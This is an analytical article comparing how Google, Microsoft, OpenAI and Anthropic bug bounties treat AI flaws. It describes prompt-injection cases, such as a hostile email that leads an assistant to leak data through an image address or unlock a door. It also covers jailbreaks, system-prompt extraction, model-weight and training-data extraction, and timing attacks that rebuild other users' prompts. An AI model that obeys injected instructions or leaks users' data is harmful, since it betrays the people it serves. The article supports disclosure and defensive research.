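Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why reports can be hard to reproduce. The same prompt can produce different answers even when the model and its settings are unchanged. Closely related models can also respond differently, and a flaw may disappear and return as Google adjusts a model. Google's staff sometimes could not reproduce a well-written report with a clear video. They could not tell whether the report was wrong, they had made a mistake, or the attack worked about once in a hundred tries.

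If an attack works 1% of the time and each try is independent, staff need 69 tries for an even chance of seeing it once. If it works 30% of the time, ten tries give a 97% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's threshold therefore excludes some attacks that its staff could reproduce without much trouble.

Those attacks could still do a lot of damage. If an attacker sent a hostile email to 1,000 employees and it worked on 30% of them, about 300 people would lose data. The threshold makes more sense as a way to save staff time than as a measure of danger. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says of its older security bounty that a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate a bug and see when it can be exploited.

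The 50% rule also leaves room for argument about how to measure the success rate. An attack with a true success rate of 50% would still succeed three times or fewer in a run of ten about 17% of the time, so a researcher who gets three successes should run many more trials before giving up. OpenAI's announcement also does not say what counts as one attempt. If two hostile emails each have an independent 30% chance of working, an attack that sends both will succeed 51% of the time. OpenAI might count the two emails as one attempt or judge each separately.

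### Problems the company already knows about

A report that meets all these conditions can still be ineligible if the issue is already known. Google does not reward known issues. Microsoft also excludes types of vulnerability for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations", so a researcher could find a new and serious example of a known type and receive no bounty.

Prompt injection makes it harder to decide what counts as a duplicate. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. If the cause is that the model sometimes obeys text it should ignore, every injection against that model could be a duplicate of the first. But if the cause is how the data leaks, a leak through an image URL and one through a calendar invitation are different flaws.

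The second approach seems fairer to researchers and more useful to engineers, because closing a route for data is much easier than making a model immune to hostile text. A report that identifies such a route probably has a better chance of qualifying than one that only rewords the instruction.

### Does Google exclude prompt injection?

The list of qualifying bugs in Google's 2025 programme includes prompt injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account, according to heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug*. In heise's example, an attacker uses a manipulated Google Calendar entry to open someone's smart shutters and switch the lights on or off. Some other press reports gave the impression that no prompt injections qualify. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both wrote that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (roughly,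 cases where a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intended) were out of scope.

These accounts are compatible if the exclusion refers to direct injection, where users type instructions into their own chats. Both reports that mention the exclusion describe the excluded problems as content-related. SecurityWeek also lists attacks that change a victim's data or leak sensitive information as in scope, and does not say they must be carried out without prompt injection. Two of the qualifying examples in *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, the unlocked door and the stolen email summary, involve injection.

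Google therefore excludes direct injection, jailbreaks and alignment issues, but accepts indirect injections that act on a victim's account or leak a victim's data. Its policy in 2023 was similar: it covered injections that were invisible to the victim and excluded users' attempts to produce bad content in their own sessions.

### Why jailbreaks go elsewhere

Google explains the exclusion by saying that a vulnerability reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It wants the programme to attract reports of security flaws and abuse. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* notes that Google asks people to report jailbreaks and alignment issues through the feedback tools inside its products.

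A year after publishing its 2023 criteria, Google explained its position on jailbreaks more fully. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact on users is hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. Finally, any model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, and preventing them all may be infeasible.

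The last two reasons apply almost as well to indirect prompt injection, which Google does reward. An attacker can reword a hostile email as easily as a jailbreak, and nobody knows how to stop every version. But indirect injection has an identifiable victim, so Google can assess the harm, such as a stolen email or an unlocked door.

That difference is a good reason not to pay for rude or false answers. In the first year, Google received just over 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six led the product teams to make a change. A reward for every offensive reply would presumably have brought in far more reports, and staff would have had to rerun the prompts in many of them repeatedly to confirm the problem.

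That is a weaker reason for excluding every jailbreak, because the harm may fall on people outside the conversation, as it would if a model helped someone make a biological weapon. The 2025 programme still excluded jailbreaks, although Google acknowledged that they have "real, negative effects" and that researchers had consistently asked it to do more to include them. Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and to find objective ways of judging their impact and identifying duplicates.

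Another objection is that a feedback button may be enough for someone who happens on a strange answer, but a researcher who has spent weeks developing a reliable jailbreak will want payment, or at least a reply. If the company offers neither, the researcher may publish the method.

OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this by running separate programmes for the more dangerous cases. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its Safety Bug Bounty but periodically invites researchers to private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty Program covers universal jailbreaks, which reliably make a model break its rules whatever the question. This narrower target gives researchers a clearer standard than "bad content" and avoids much of Google's difficulty with counting, because one universal technique replaces many individual prompts.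 These programmes are probably a better answer to dangerous jailbreaks than an ordinary security bounty or a feedback button.

### Five reports under the rules

The table applies the rules to five reports, assuming that the provider makes the assistant, the product is in scope and nobody has reported the flaw before. Each leak starts with a hostile email from a stranger. The fifth report describes the same zero-click leak as the third, except that it works only three times in ten.

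| Report | Google's AI programme (October 2025) | Microsoft's Copilot bounty (April 2026) | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Anthropic's bounty (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rude answer in one's own chat | No; use the product's feedback tool | No; a content issue | No; OpenAI gives rude language as an example of what it excludes | No; a model response |
| An injection that affects only oneself | Probably not; no victim | No; explicitly excluded | Not as an attack on a victim's agent | Probably not, unless it also reveals a flaw in the code |
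| A zero-click email leak | Yes | Yes; Critical | Yes, if it works at least half the time | Unclear |
| The same leak, but the victim must click | Probably, unless the click amounts to approval | Yes; Important | Probably, at the same success rate; the rules do not mention clicks | Unclear |
| A zero-click leak that works three times in ten | Possibly, if staff can reproduce it | Possibly; no minimum rate | No, under the rule for hijacked agents | Unclear, and staff must be able to reproduce it |

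"Yes" means the report fits the published rules, though each company decides whether a report qualifies. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit when it rates severity, so it could rate the unreliable leak lower than the reliable one.

An injection that affects only the researcher might still interest OpenAI if it exposed a different problem. The Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the researcher can show "plausible and material harm". The unreliable leak might still be considered under the security bounty, because OpenAI's staff can move reports there. That would make most sense if the researcher had found a conventional flaw behind the leak, such as a filter that failed to block an outside image.

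A researcher reporting a leak to Anthropic would do best to describe it as a failure of the product's code, if the evidence supports that. For example, if a malicious email caused the leak, the researcher could write "The application sent a file to an outside address without the required confirmation" rather than "Claude followed an instruction in an email," which sounds like a complaint about the model's response.

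## Which model-theft and privacy reports qualify for a bounty

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all accept some reports of attacks that reveal secret information about a model, but their criteria differ. Recovering one layer of a secret model may count as a Critical vulnerability under Microsoft's definition but not qualify under Google's. Google and Microsoft judge reports of leaked training data mostly by how confidential the data was.

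### How much of a model an attacker has to get

Google's October 2023 criteria cover attacks that extract the "exact architecture or weights" of a confidential or proprietary model. They exclude attacks that recover these imprecisely and attacks on models that are not confidential.

An attacker who can only query a model has almost no chance of meeting this condition for weights, because several sets of weights would produce the same answers and the attacker cannot tell which one the provider uses. Taken literally, Google's 2023 wording covers a stolen weight file but excludes a copy built from queries, even if it behaves identically to the original.

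Attackers can learn some of a model's architecture exactly, as Carlini and colleagues did with the hidden sizes of OpenAI's models. But the hidden size is only one of the numbers that describe an architecture, and Google did not specify whether recovering one number exactly would qualify for a bounty.

Google seems to have become stricter about model theft when it moved AI reports into a separate programme in October 2025. VPNHub's *google launches ai vulnerability reward program* describes the requirement as "complete, detailed, and confidential model parameters", which a single layer would not meet. *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* has similar wording and gives exposed Google APIs as an example of how parameters might leak. Neither account mentions architecture, so a report that reveals only a model's dimensions may have had a better chance in 2023 than now.

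Microsoft defines model theft more broadly than Google's 2023 wording does. Its definition includes inferring a model's architecture or weights, with no minimum share of the weights. Microsoft's example is a functionally equivalent copy, which Google's wording would exclude. Microsoft rates the flaw by how the architecture or weights are classified: Critical if they are confidential or highly confidential, Important if they are "general", and Low if they are public.

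Microsoft gives no figure for the confidence or accuracy it requires, which might matter for results like the two 2024 estimates of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden size. OpenAI confirmed the estimate by Carlini and colleagues. Finlayson and colleagues partly guessed theirs, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for better evidence before calling it an extraction, even if it is right.

A Critical rating does not guarantee payment. Under its Copilot bounty, Microsoft sends researchers who find flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI, so someone who extracted that model's weights through Copilot would probably have to follow OpenAI's rules instead.

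OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers leaks of hidden reasoning and other proprietary information, and does not require the leaked information to be exact or complete. Xint's recovery of hidden reasoning, for which OpenAI paid in October, seems to fit well. Secret weights should also count as proprietary information, although OpenAI does not name them in its announcement.

Under its older security bounty, OpenAI may reward academic research on the disclosure of model weights or training data "in some very limited cases", according to an undated rules page on the bounty platform Bugcrowd. Researchers have to email their papers to OpenAI instead of filing an ordinary bug report. This route seems well suited to a partial extraction, but OpenAI promises only to consider the paper.

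### Four ways to learn about training data

A privacy attack uses a model to learn about its training data or about another user's input. Four types target training data. To see how they differ, suppose a clinic trains a language model on its patients' records to help doctors write letters, and an outsider can query the model and see logprobs.

In **membership inference**, an attacker who has a particular record, or a good guess at it, tries to determine whether it was in the training data. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so the attacker measures how well the model predicts the record. Suppose the record's average logprob per token is −0.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 61% for each correct token. If similar records from outside the training data average −2.5, or about 8%, this record was probably in the training data.

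**Attribute inference** fills in a missing detail about a person. An attacker who knows a patient's name, age and town can ask the model to complete a sentence about her diagnosis and compare the probabilities of different answers. If the model gives epilepsy a probability of 40% for her but 1% for invented patients of the same age from the same town, that suggests it has memorised something about her. If it gives diabetes 20% in both cases, it has only learned how common diabetes is.

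**Property inference** reveals something about the dataset as a whole, such as the proportion of patients treated for addiction. The attacker could train some models on artificial records with 10% addiction patients and others on records with 40%, learn how the two groups' answers differ, and check which group the clinic's model resembles more. This exposes no individual patient, but the clinic may want to keep the figure from competitors or insurers.

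**Training data reconstruction** produces a sufficiently accurate copy of a training record. The attacker might give the model the first line of a typical record and ask it to continue, or generate large amounts of text and look for passages the model has memorised. Unlike membership inference, this can reveal records the attacker knew nothing about.

Microsoft rates all four by how confidential the training data is. The table also includes input extraction, which reveals what another user has typed or uploaded.

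| Attack | Confidential or highly confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Attribute inference | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Property inference | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Training data reconstruction | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Input extraction | Important | Low | Low |

None of these reaches Critical, the rating for stealing a confidential model. Microsoft rates attacks that reveal a record's contents higher than those that reveal only its presence in the training data. This is usually sensible, but presence can reveal just as much. If a model was trained on records from a clinic that treats only addiction, anyone who learns that a person's record was included also learns that person's diagnosis. A researcher who finds this could reasonably report it as attribute inference, which Microsoft rates Important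 for confidential data.

The requirement for sufficient confidence is particularly hard to meet with membership inference. Suppose a test correctly flags 90% of records that were in the training data and wrongly flags 5% of those that were not. About 95% of the flags will be right if half the records tested were in the training data, but fewer than 2% will be right if only one in 1,000 was. A researcher therefore needs to report the false-positive rate and how they chose the records to test, as well as the share of training records the test caught.

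#### Extraction from a production model

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues described the best-known measured case of training data reconstruction from a production model. They asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, to repeat a single word forever. After many repetitions, the model sometimes produced other text instead, part of which it had memorised. For about $200 in queries, the team collected more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, including some people's contact details.

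The team confirmed that the passages were memorised by finding exact matches in a huge collection of web text. This was strong evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long passage word for word by chance. But the method could only confirm passages that had already appeared online.

A report showing that a model reproduces public training data may not qualify for a bounty. Google's 2023 criteria cover reconstruction of training items that leak "sensitive, non-public information", and exclude items that are non-sensitive or public. Microsoft would rate the reconstruction of public data Low. A phone number copied from a public web page is personal, but a reviewer at either company could treat it as public. To show that a model had memorised non-public data, a researcher would need a private source to compare it with, such as their own unpublished documents, or would have to ask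 the company to search its training data.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed et al., January 2026) reports extracting much longer texts than earlier work did, with nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel recovered from a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about three quarters of it from Gemini 2.5 Pro. This shows that production models can still reproduce long stretches of training text, but a published novel is not private. Google's 2023 criteria also exclude output that appears to be copyrighted and direct those complaints to a separate channel.

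Google's criteria and its abuse-bounty rules both define training data extraction as reconstructing word-for-word examples that contain sensitive information, and add that this is "also called membership inference". Microsoft and most researchers treat these as different attacks. Someone who only shows that a known record was in the training data has not reconstructed it, so it is unclear whether Google would accept the report, even if the record were sensitive.

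Meta's bounty also covers the extraction of training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of AI developers, *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities*. The comparison lists model inversion, which works backwards from a model's outputs to its training data, as one method.

There is little public evidence of how often such reports succeed. In its review of the first year of AI bounties, Google named training data exfiltration among the new types of bug it was seeing, but it did not publish how many of its about 140 reports concerned training data or how many of those earned a reward.

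### Another user's input

Microsoft's example of input extraction is a message crafted to make a model reveal part of what someone else has typed. A language model does not normally carry text from one customer's request to another's. This can happen only if the provider trained the model on the first customer's text, or if some part of the service put that text into the second customer's request. In the latter case, the fault is probably in ordinary software that should keep users' data separate.

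An attacker may also be able to infer another user's prompt from response times. To save computing power, a service can store its intermediate results for a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, so the second reply arrives slightly sooner. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues that used these timing differences to reconstruct other users' prompts.

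In principle, the attacker can guess the prompt one token at a time and keep each guess that produces a faster reply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and ignoring timing errors, finding ten unknown tokens this way would take at most a million guesses, compared with up to 10⁵⁰ if the attacker guessed all ten at once.

It is unclear how Microsoft would class such an attack. A reviewer could treat it as inferring information through the model, because the attacker uses the normal interface, which Microsoft gives as an example. But the leak comes from the software that stores and reuses results, so a reviewer could also treat it as ordinary information disclosure.

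#### A leak or an invention?

These reports are difficult to assess, as Adam Uzonyi's case shows. Uzonyi, who runs a programming school, was using ChatGPT normally when it gave him detailed medical information unrelated to his conversation or files. Reviewers closed his first report as not reproducible and marked a follow-up as a duplicate, and he then filed a third.

OpenAI reopened the case after an internal review found an underlying technical problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions". It fixed the problem, rated the report P1 (Bugcrowd's highest priority), and paid $2,000.

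Uzonyi's account is inconsistent about what OpenAI confirmed. He writes in his abstract that OpenAI confirmed the information was real and belonged to another user, but in his record of the case he writes that OpenAI did not confirm this, or that the output contained personal or health information. The more cautious version is probably safer to rely on. The payment is good evidence of a real flaw, but it does not establish that ChatGPT showed him a real patient's records.

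The title of his report also calls the problem prompt injection, although he used no hostile instructions. Uzonyi attributes that wording to the labels used in the reporting process and describes the flaw as a failure to keep users' data separate.

He suggests that a fault in the stored results might have mixed one person's text into another's request, or that a document search might have included files that weren't the user's. Both are guesses, because he had no access to OpenAI's systems and did not run controlled tests to tell them apart.

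A reviewer who sees only the chat cannot easily tell a leaked medical record from one the model made up. OpenAI's security rules exclude hallucinations, including cases where the model is "pretending" to reveal secrets. Only the company can compare the text with its logs and stored files. Uzonyi recommends that a reviewer with access to those logs and files check any report of another person's data before anyone closes it. He also treats detailed, consistent information as a sign that a leak may be real. This is weak evidence, since language models are good at inventing consistent details, but it may still justify a check.

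A researcher looking for such leaks can avoid most of this uncertainty by putting a random string of 16 hexadecimal digits in one of their own accounts and trying to retrieve it from another. A model would have about one chance in 18 billion billion of guessing the string in a single attempt, so a match would be almost conclusive evidence of a leak.

OpenAI's security rules tell researchers who come across other people's data by accident to stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies. This protects the person whose data leaked, but it leaves the researcher with little evidence if a reviewer cannot reproduce the problem.

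### When a system prompt counts

Microsoft does not consider it a vulnerability to extract a system prompt, whether by talking to the service or in some other way. In 2023, Google accepted reports of extracted system prompts, but only if the prompt contained sensitive information.

For example, the firm with the email assistant might put its house style in the system prompt. An outside researcher who extracted it would have nothing to report under Google's or Microsoft's rules. If the prompt also contained a database password, Google's 2023 criteria would cover the extraction. Microsoft's rule still would not, so the researcher would have to base the report on the exposed password and the access it gave.

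A good argument for Microsoft's position is that a model may repeat anything it reads, so operators should assume that users can see the system prompt and keep passwords out of it. Paying for every extracted prompt would suggest that operators can rely on prompts staying secret. Google's rule has the advantage of covering the mistake operators actually make, which is putting secrets there anyway. The two companies may reach similar results if Microsoft treats the exposed password as a separate flaw.

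It is unclear whether Google has kept the specific wording of its 2023 rule. SecurityWeek's summary of the October 2025 programme listed leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval but did not mention system prompts. Infosecurity Magazine also listed sensitive data exfiltration, with no separate rule for prompts. A system prompt would probably still qualify as sensitive data if it contained a customer's data or a working password, but probably not if it contained only a house style.

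OpenAI's March 2026 announcement has no specific rule on system prompts. One of OpenAI's own prompts might count as "other OpenAI proprietary information". But the company's security bounty excludes issues about the content of prompts and responses unless they have an additional security impact that OpenAI can verify directly. A report of an extracted system prompt with nothing sensitive in it would therefore be weak.

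Researchers also need to show that they have the real prompt, because a model asked for its instructions may generate false ones. Getting the same long text in several new chats would be better evidence than getting it once, but not conclusive, since a model can generate the same false text more than once.

### Judging five reports

The table below shows how these rules apply to five reports, assuming that the company receiving each report owns the model, that the product is in scope and that nobody has reported the problem before. The weights are confidential in all but the third report.

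| Report | Google (2023 criteria and press accounts of the October 2025 rules) | Microsoft (undated severity table) | OpenAI (March 2026 programme and undated security rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, recovered up to an invertible matrix | Probably not; neither exact nor complete | Probably model theft, rated Critical | Possibly, as proprietary information or academic research |
| A distilled student that usually gives the same answers | No; the weights are still secret | Probably not; the copy is not functionally equivalent | Probably not, unless the researcher also recovered hidden reasoning |
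| The weights of an openly published model | No; not confidential | Low | No; the report exposes nothing secret |
| Proof that a public record was in the training data | No; public information | Low | Probably not, except perhaps as academic research |
| Another user's confidential input | Yes, as a leak of sensitive information | Important | Yes, most likely under the security bounty |

Microsoft's column gives severity ratings rather than payment decisions, but the Copilot bounty would not pay for either of the flaws rated Low.

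The fourth report's rating depends on whether "public" describes a person's details or the dataset that contains them. A person's name and address may be in a telephone directory, while the fact that a clinic trained a model on them is private. Microsoft bases severity ratings on the classification of the training data, so it could rate such a report Moderate if it regarded the clinic's dataset as confidential. The Low rating in the table assumes that the dataset is also public, such as a collection of newspaper articles.

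#### Whether the 2024 disclosures earned a reward

The first report in the table is essentially the one Carlini and colleagues sent to Google and OpenAI in December 2023. Whether either company paid for it is not public. Neither their blog post nor the main text of their paper mentions a reward, and Finlayson and colleagues do not mention one either.

There are reasons to doubt that Google paid a bounty. It had published its criteria about two months earlier, and they excluded weights that an attacker had not extracted precisely. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, and bounties are meant for outsiders. The university authors might still have been eligible, particularly under OpenAI's provision for academic research, if that provision existed in 2023.

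Finlayson and colleagues collected their data after the other team had warned the companies. This would have been a further obstacle to a bounty, at least at Google, which does not reward known issues. They also argued that their findings did not require providers to change their interfaces, which would have been unusual in a bounty request.

Google nevertheless changed its interface in response to the first team's report, so its criteria seem to have excluded a finding that it thought worth acting on. A company that wants to stop attackers from extracting a whole model should want to hear about partial extractions before that happens, and Microsoft's broader definition gives researchers more reason to report them. Google's narrower criteria may still be a reasonable way to limit payments for findings with little immediate practical effect.

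## Responsibility, permitted testing and payment

A researcher who finds a flaw in a product like the email assistant first has to work out whether to tell the firm, the cloud host or the model developer. That choice can also affect which tests are lawful and how much the researcher is paid.

### Who should receive a report

If a hostile email makes the assistant put a contract price into an image address, and the employee's software then fetches the image, any of the three companies might have to fix something.

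| Possible owner | What may have gone wrong | How the report could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Its application displays images from any website | The firm has no disclosure policy or bounty |
| The host | A filter or standard component that it supplies let the address through | The host blames the customer's application |
| The developer | The model followed a stranger's instruction | The developer regards this as model behaviour, or the assistant as someone else's product |

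The researcher should usually tell the firm first, because it can stop the leak quickly by blocking outside images. To find out whether the host or the model's developer shares the fault, the researcher could build a small assistant in their own account on the same service and change one part at a time. The host needs to know if the leak occurs in any application that uses its standard components, and the developer needs to know if its model follows the instruction nine times in ten when other models almost never do.

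Even so, all three could turn the report away. Microsoft excludes "vulnerabilities in user-created content or applications" from its Copilot bounty. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in a copy from March 2025, do not authorise tests of applications that customers run on Google's cloud, though customers can authorise tests of their own. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers agents such as ChatGPT Agent, but a report about another firm's assistant might not qualify just because the assistant uses an OpenAI model. Each limit is reasonable, since a host can't repair its customers' code. But if the firm has no disclosure policy, nobody has promised to read the report or pay for it.

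Responsibility can also be unclear when a large company owns the product. Microsoft's Copilot bounty includes third-party components, but Microsoft refers flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. An injection that leaks a Copilot user's data depends on both the model and the software around it. Microsoft seems the better company to report it to, because its users are at risk and it can block the route the data takes.

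Google runs separate bounties for cloud and AI products. A flaw in Gmail's AI features belongs to the AI programme, while a storage flaw like the one in Vertex AI Experiments would presumably belong to the cloud programme. Researchers don't have to pick the right programme, because Google passes a report to another panel if that would earn the researcher more. OpenAI also moves reports between its safety and security programmes.

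Neither company promises to do this when the right recipient is a different company. GitHub's terms allow it to give an affected third party the substance of a report, without identifying the researcher, but only after it has notified the researcher and the third party has promised not to take legal action. A researcher who suspects several companies could also write to all of them at once, or ask a clearing house such as CERT/CC to coordinate.

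### What researchers may test

Google tells researchers to target only their own accounts. Microsoft asks Copilot researchers to put "MSOBB" in the name of their test account where possible, to show that they are doing security research. In OpenAI's safety programme, researchers may use only their own test accounts as victims, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. These rules suit prompt injection fairly well, because one person can play both attacker and victim.

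Agents that use other companies' services are harder to test. OpenAI accepts reports about MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, but the tests must comply with the terms of any third party involved. If the email assistant also reads a calendar run by another company, the researcher must also check that company's terms.

Researchers also have to decide how far to go in proving harm. Google judges a cloud flaw by the impact the report demonstrates, not by its potential impact. Yet it tells researchers to report a potential problem as soon as they discover it, and promises that its panel will consider the maximum impact. The safest course is probably to complete the attack on dummy data, stop, and describe what else an attacker could reach.

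These rules don't fit weight extraction well, because the researcher doesn't need a victim's account but does recover information that belongs to the provider. A November 2025 copy of OpenAI's security rules forbids researchers from accessing other people's data, "including confidential OpenAI data", which seems to include secret weights. The same rules invite academic papers on the disclosure of model weights, so OpenAI evidently doesn't want to discourage all such work. A researcher could follow both provisions by testing the method on a downloadable model and asking permission before trying it on a production one, as the 2024 team did with OpenAI.

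The number of queries may also be a problem. Google's cloud rules discourage tools that automatically generate very large amounts of traffic, and weight extraction can take over a million queries.

Terms of service often forbid reverse engineering, which could include calculating a model's weights from its answers. OpenAI's security policy overrides its other agreements where they conflict, but this helps only with research that the policy allows.

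### The case for legal protection

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that such terms hold back useful research. Outsiders find flaws that a developer's own staff miss, but the terms often forbid the tests that would reveal them. A researcher who tests anyway risks losing an account or being sued. Attackers have less reason to obey the terms, so they may keep exploiting flaws that honest researchers are afraid to study.

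The group knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had suspended the most. It repeatedly suspended an artist without warning or refunds while the artist was investigating whether its model copied existing images.

Evidence that researchers avoid important work is weaker. It comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and the authors acknowledged that this sample excluded people who had decided not to do safety research at all. As evidence of legal risk, they cited earlier cases against security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law. They also noted that OpenAI had tried to get a New York Times lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research on OpenAI's model was hacking.

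Longpre and colleagues asked developers to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the first, a developer would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure policy, and would waive any terms that prohibited the research. The developer could not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic then reserved for themselves. Under the second, the developer would try not to penalise researchers' accounts and would offer an appeal when it suspended one. Universities and non-profits could vet researchers in advance and give them access through the institution's keys.

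#### The providers' difficulty

A provider's main problem is telling researchers from attackers. A researcher trying to recover hidden reasoning may send the same requests as the thousands of users whose attempts OpenAI stopped in July 2026. If anyone could avoid suspension by claiming to do research, attackers would make the same claim.

Longpre and colleagues answered that a company can judge people's conduct afterwards and protect only those who obeyed the law and the disclosure rules. This works well for lawsuits, which are brought after the conduct. It helps less with suspensions, because a provider may have to decide within minutes whether to stop a suspicious campaign. Vetting by universities would make that decision easier but could leave out independent researchers, who submit many bug reports.

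Providers also worry that a researcher will publish a flaw before the provider has fixed it. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but wants to coordinate the timing to prevent harm to its services and customers, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

#### What researchers have gained since

After seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

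On January 20, 2026, the bug bounty platform HackerOne (2026) announced standard terms for AI research. Companies that adopt them agree to refrain from legal action over good-faith research, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. *Safe Harbor*, HackerOne's guide for its customers, adds that a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw protection retroactively. This guidance addresses the discretion that Longpre and colleagues objected to.

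The protection is still patchy. Companies have to opt in to the AI terms, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research is on by default for new programmes. The AI terms apply only to systems the company owns or controls, which limits their value for products with several owners. HackerOne's list of commitments also doesn't include keeping researchers' accounts open, so the terms are closer to the legal safe harbour than to the technical one.

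A company's promise can't prevent a criminal prosecution either. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the US Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy defines good-faith security research as testing for a security flaw or vulnerability. An attempt to steal dummy data through prompt injection should fit that definition much better than a test of whether a model gives biased answers.

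### What each flaw can earn

The table gives the highest advertised rewards before bonuses. Google's figure for model theft comes from Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. The maximum for OpenAI's safety programme comes from SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. That maximum applies to severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear recommendations for fixing them.

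| Programme and date | Type of flaw | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot, April 2026 | Code injection | $30,000 |
| Microsoft Copilot, April 2026 | Ordinary information disclosure | $12,000 |
| Microsoft Copilot, April 2026 | Inference manipulation | $8,000 |
| Microsoft Copilot, April 2026 | Inferential information disclosure | $8,000 |
| Google AI, October 2025 | Rogue actions that change a victim's account or data | $20,000 |
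| Google AI, October 2025 | Theft of sensitive data | $15,000 |
| Google AI, October 2025 | Model theft | $5,000 |
| Google Cloud, March 2025 | Breach of the production environment | $101,010 |
| OpenAI safety, March 2026 | AI-specific abuse and safety flaws | $7,500 |
| OpenAI security, November 2026 | Critical flaw in a core product | $30,000 |
| OpenAI security, November 2026 | Exceptional critical flaw | $100,000 |

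Microsoft rates the theft of confidential weights Critical in its bug bar, but the reward also depends on the type of flaw. A researcher who infers the weights from a model's answers normally earns at most $8,000, while one who finds the same weights in badly configured storage could earn $12,000.

A researcher can sometimes earn more by showing that an attack has a more serious effect. Microsoft pays only the highest award a report qualifies for. If hostile text changes what Copilot does, the limit is $8,000. If the researcher shows that the text also lets an attacker run code on Microsoft's systems, the report might qualify for up to $30,000.

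#### Whether OpenAI's increases cover AI-specific flaws

OpenAI raised its security rewards on November 2, 2026. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security. The base maximum had been $100,000 since 2025, when OpenAI raised it from $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*.

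In one of OpenAI's examples, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. The higher figure seems to include every available bonus. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives multipliers of 1.15 for a high-quality report and 1.30 for a recently launched feature, and its example implies another 1.15 for the top loyalty level. Together they raise a base reward of $30,000 to about $51,577, and one of $100,000 to the widely reported $172,000.

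The increases apply to the security programme. Help Net Security's report doesn't mention the safety programme, so a researcher who hijacks someone's agent can probably still expect at most $7,500. OpenAI could pay more if it moved the researcher's submission to the security programme, for example because the hijacked agent exposed a way to take over the victim's account. Classifying a flaw as "security" rather than "safety" could therefore change the payment by tens of thousands of dollars.

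OpenAI promised to make up the difference on security bounties it had awarded in the 30 days before the announcement. The promise might also cover Xint's $6,000 bounty for recovering hidden reasoning, depending on when OpenAI awarded it and under which programme.

### What the gaps reveal about incentives

A researcher who works mainly for bounties has good reason to look for code flaws instead of ways to extract weights. A $5,000 or $7,500 reward would not have covered the estimated $8,000 in queries needed to extract the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat version, and Microsoft's $8,000 reward would have left nothing for the researcher's time. Prompt injection is much cheaper to study, because a researcher can often test it with two accounts and a few emails.

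But the gaps do not show that Google values its weights at $5,000. Someone who obtained them by breaking into Google Cloud's production environment might qualify for up to $101,010 under the cloud programme. Companies also base rewards on how many reports they expect and how hard the flaws are to find, not only on the damage a flaw could do. Even so, the low figure for model theft is a little puzzling, because if Google thinks complete extraction is nearly impossible, it could offer much more and expect to pay almost nothing extra.

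Maximum rewards are also a poor guide to what researchers receive. Google paid just over $50,000 for generative AI reports in the first year, and by October 2025 had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products, according to SecurityWeek. It paid nearly $12 million across all its bounties in 2024 alone. The AI total may be much smaller because rewards are lower, there are fewer valid reports or the programme is new, and the published figures don't separate these explanations.

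### Floods of AI-written reports

Researchers now use AI models to look for flaws and write up what they find. Google said in *Expanding Transparency* that it was receiving 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023 and that the average report was three times as long.

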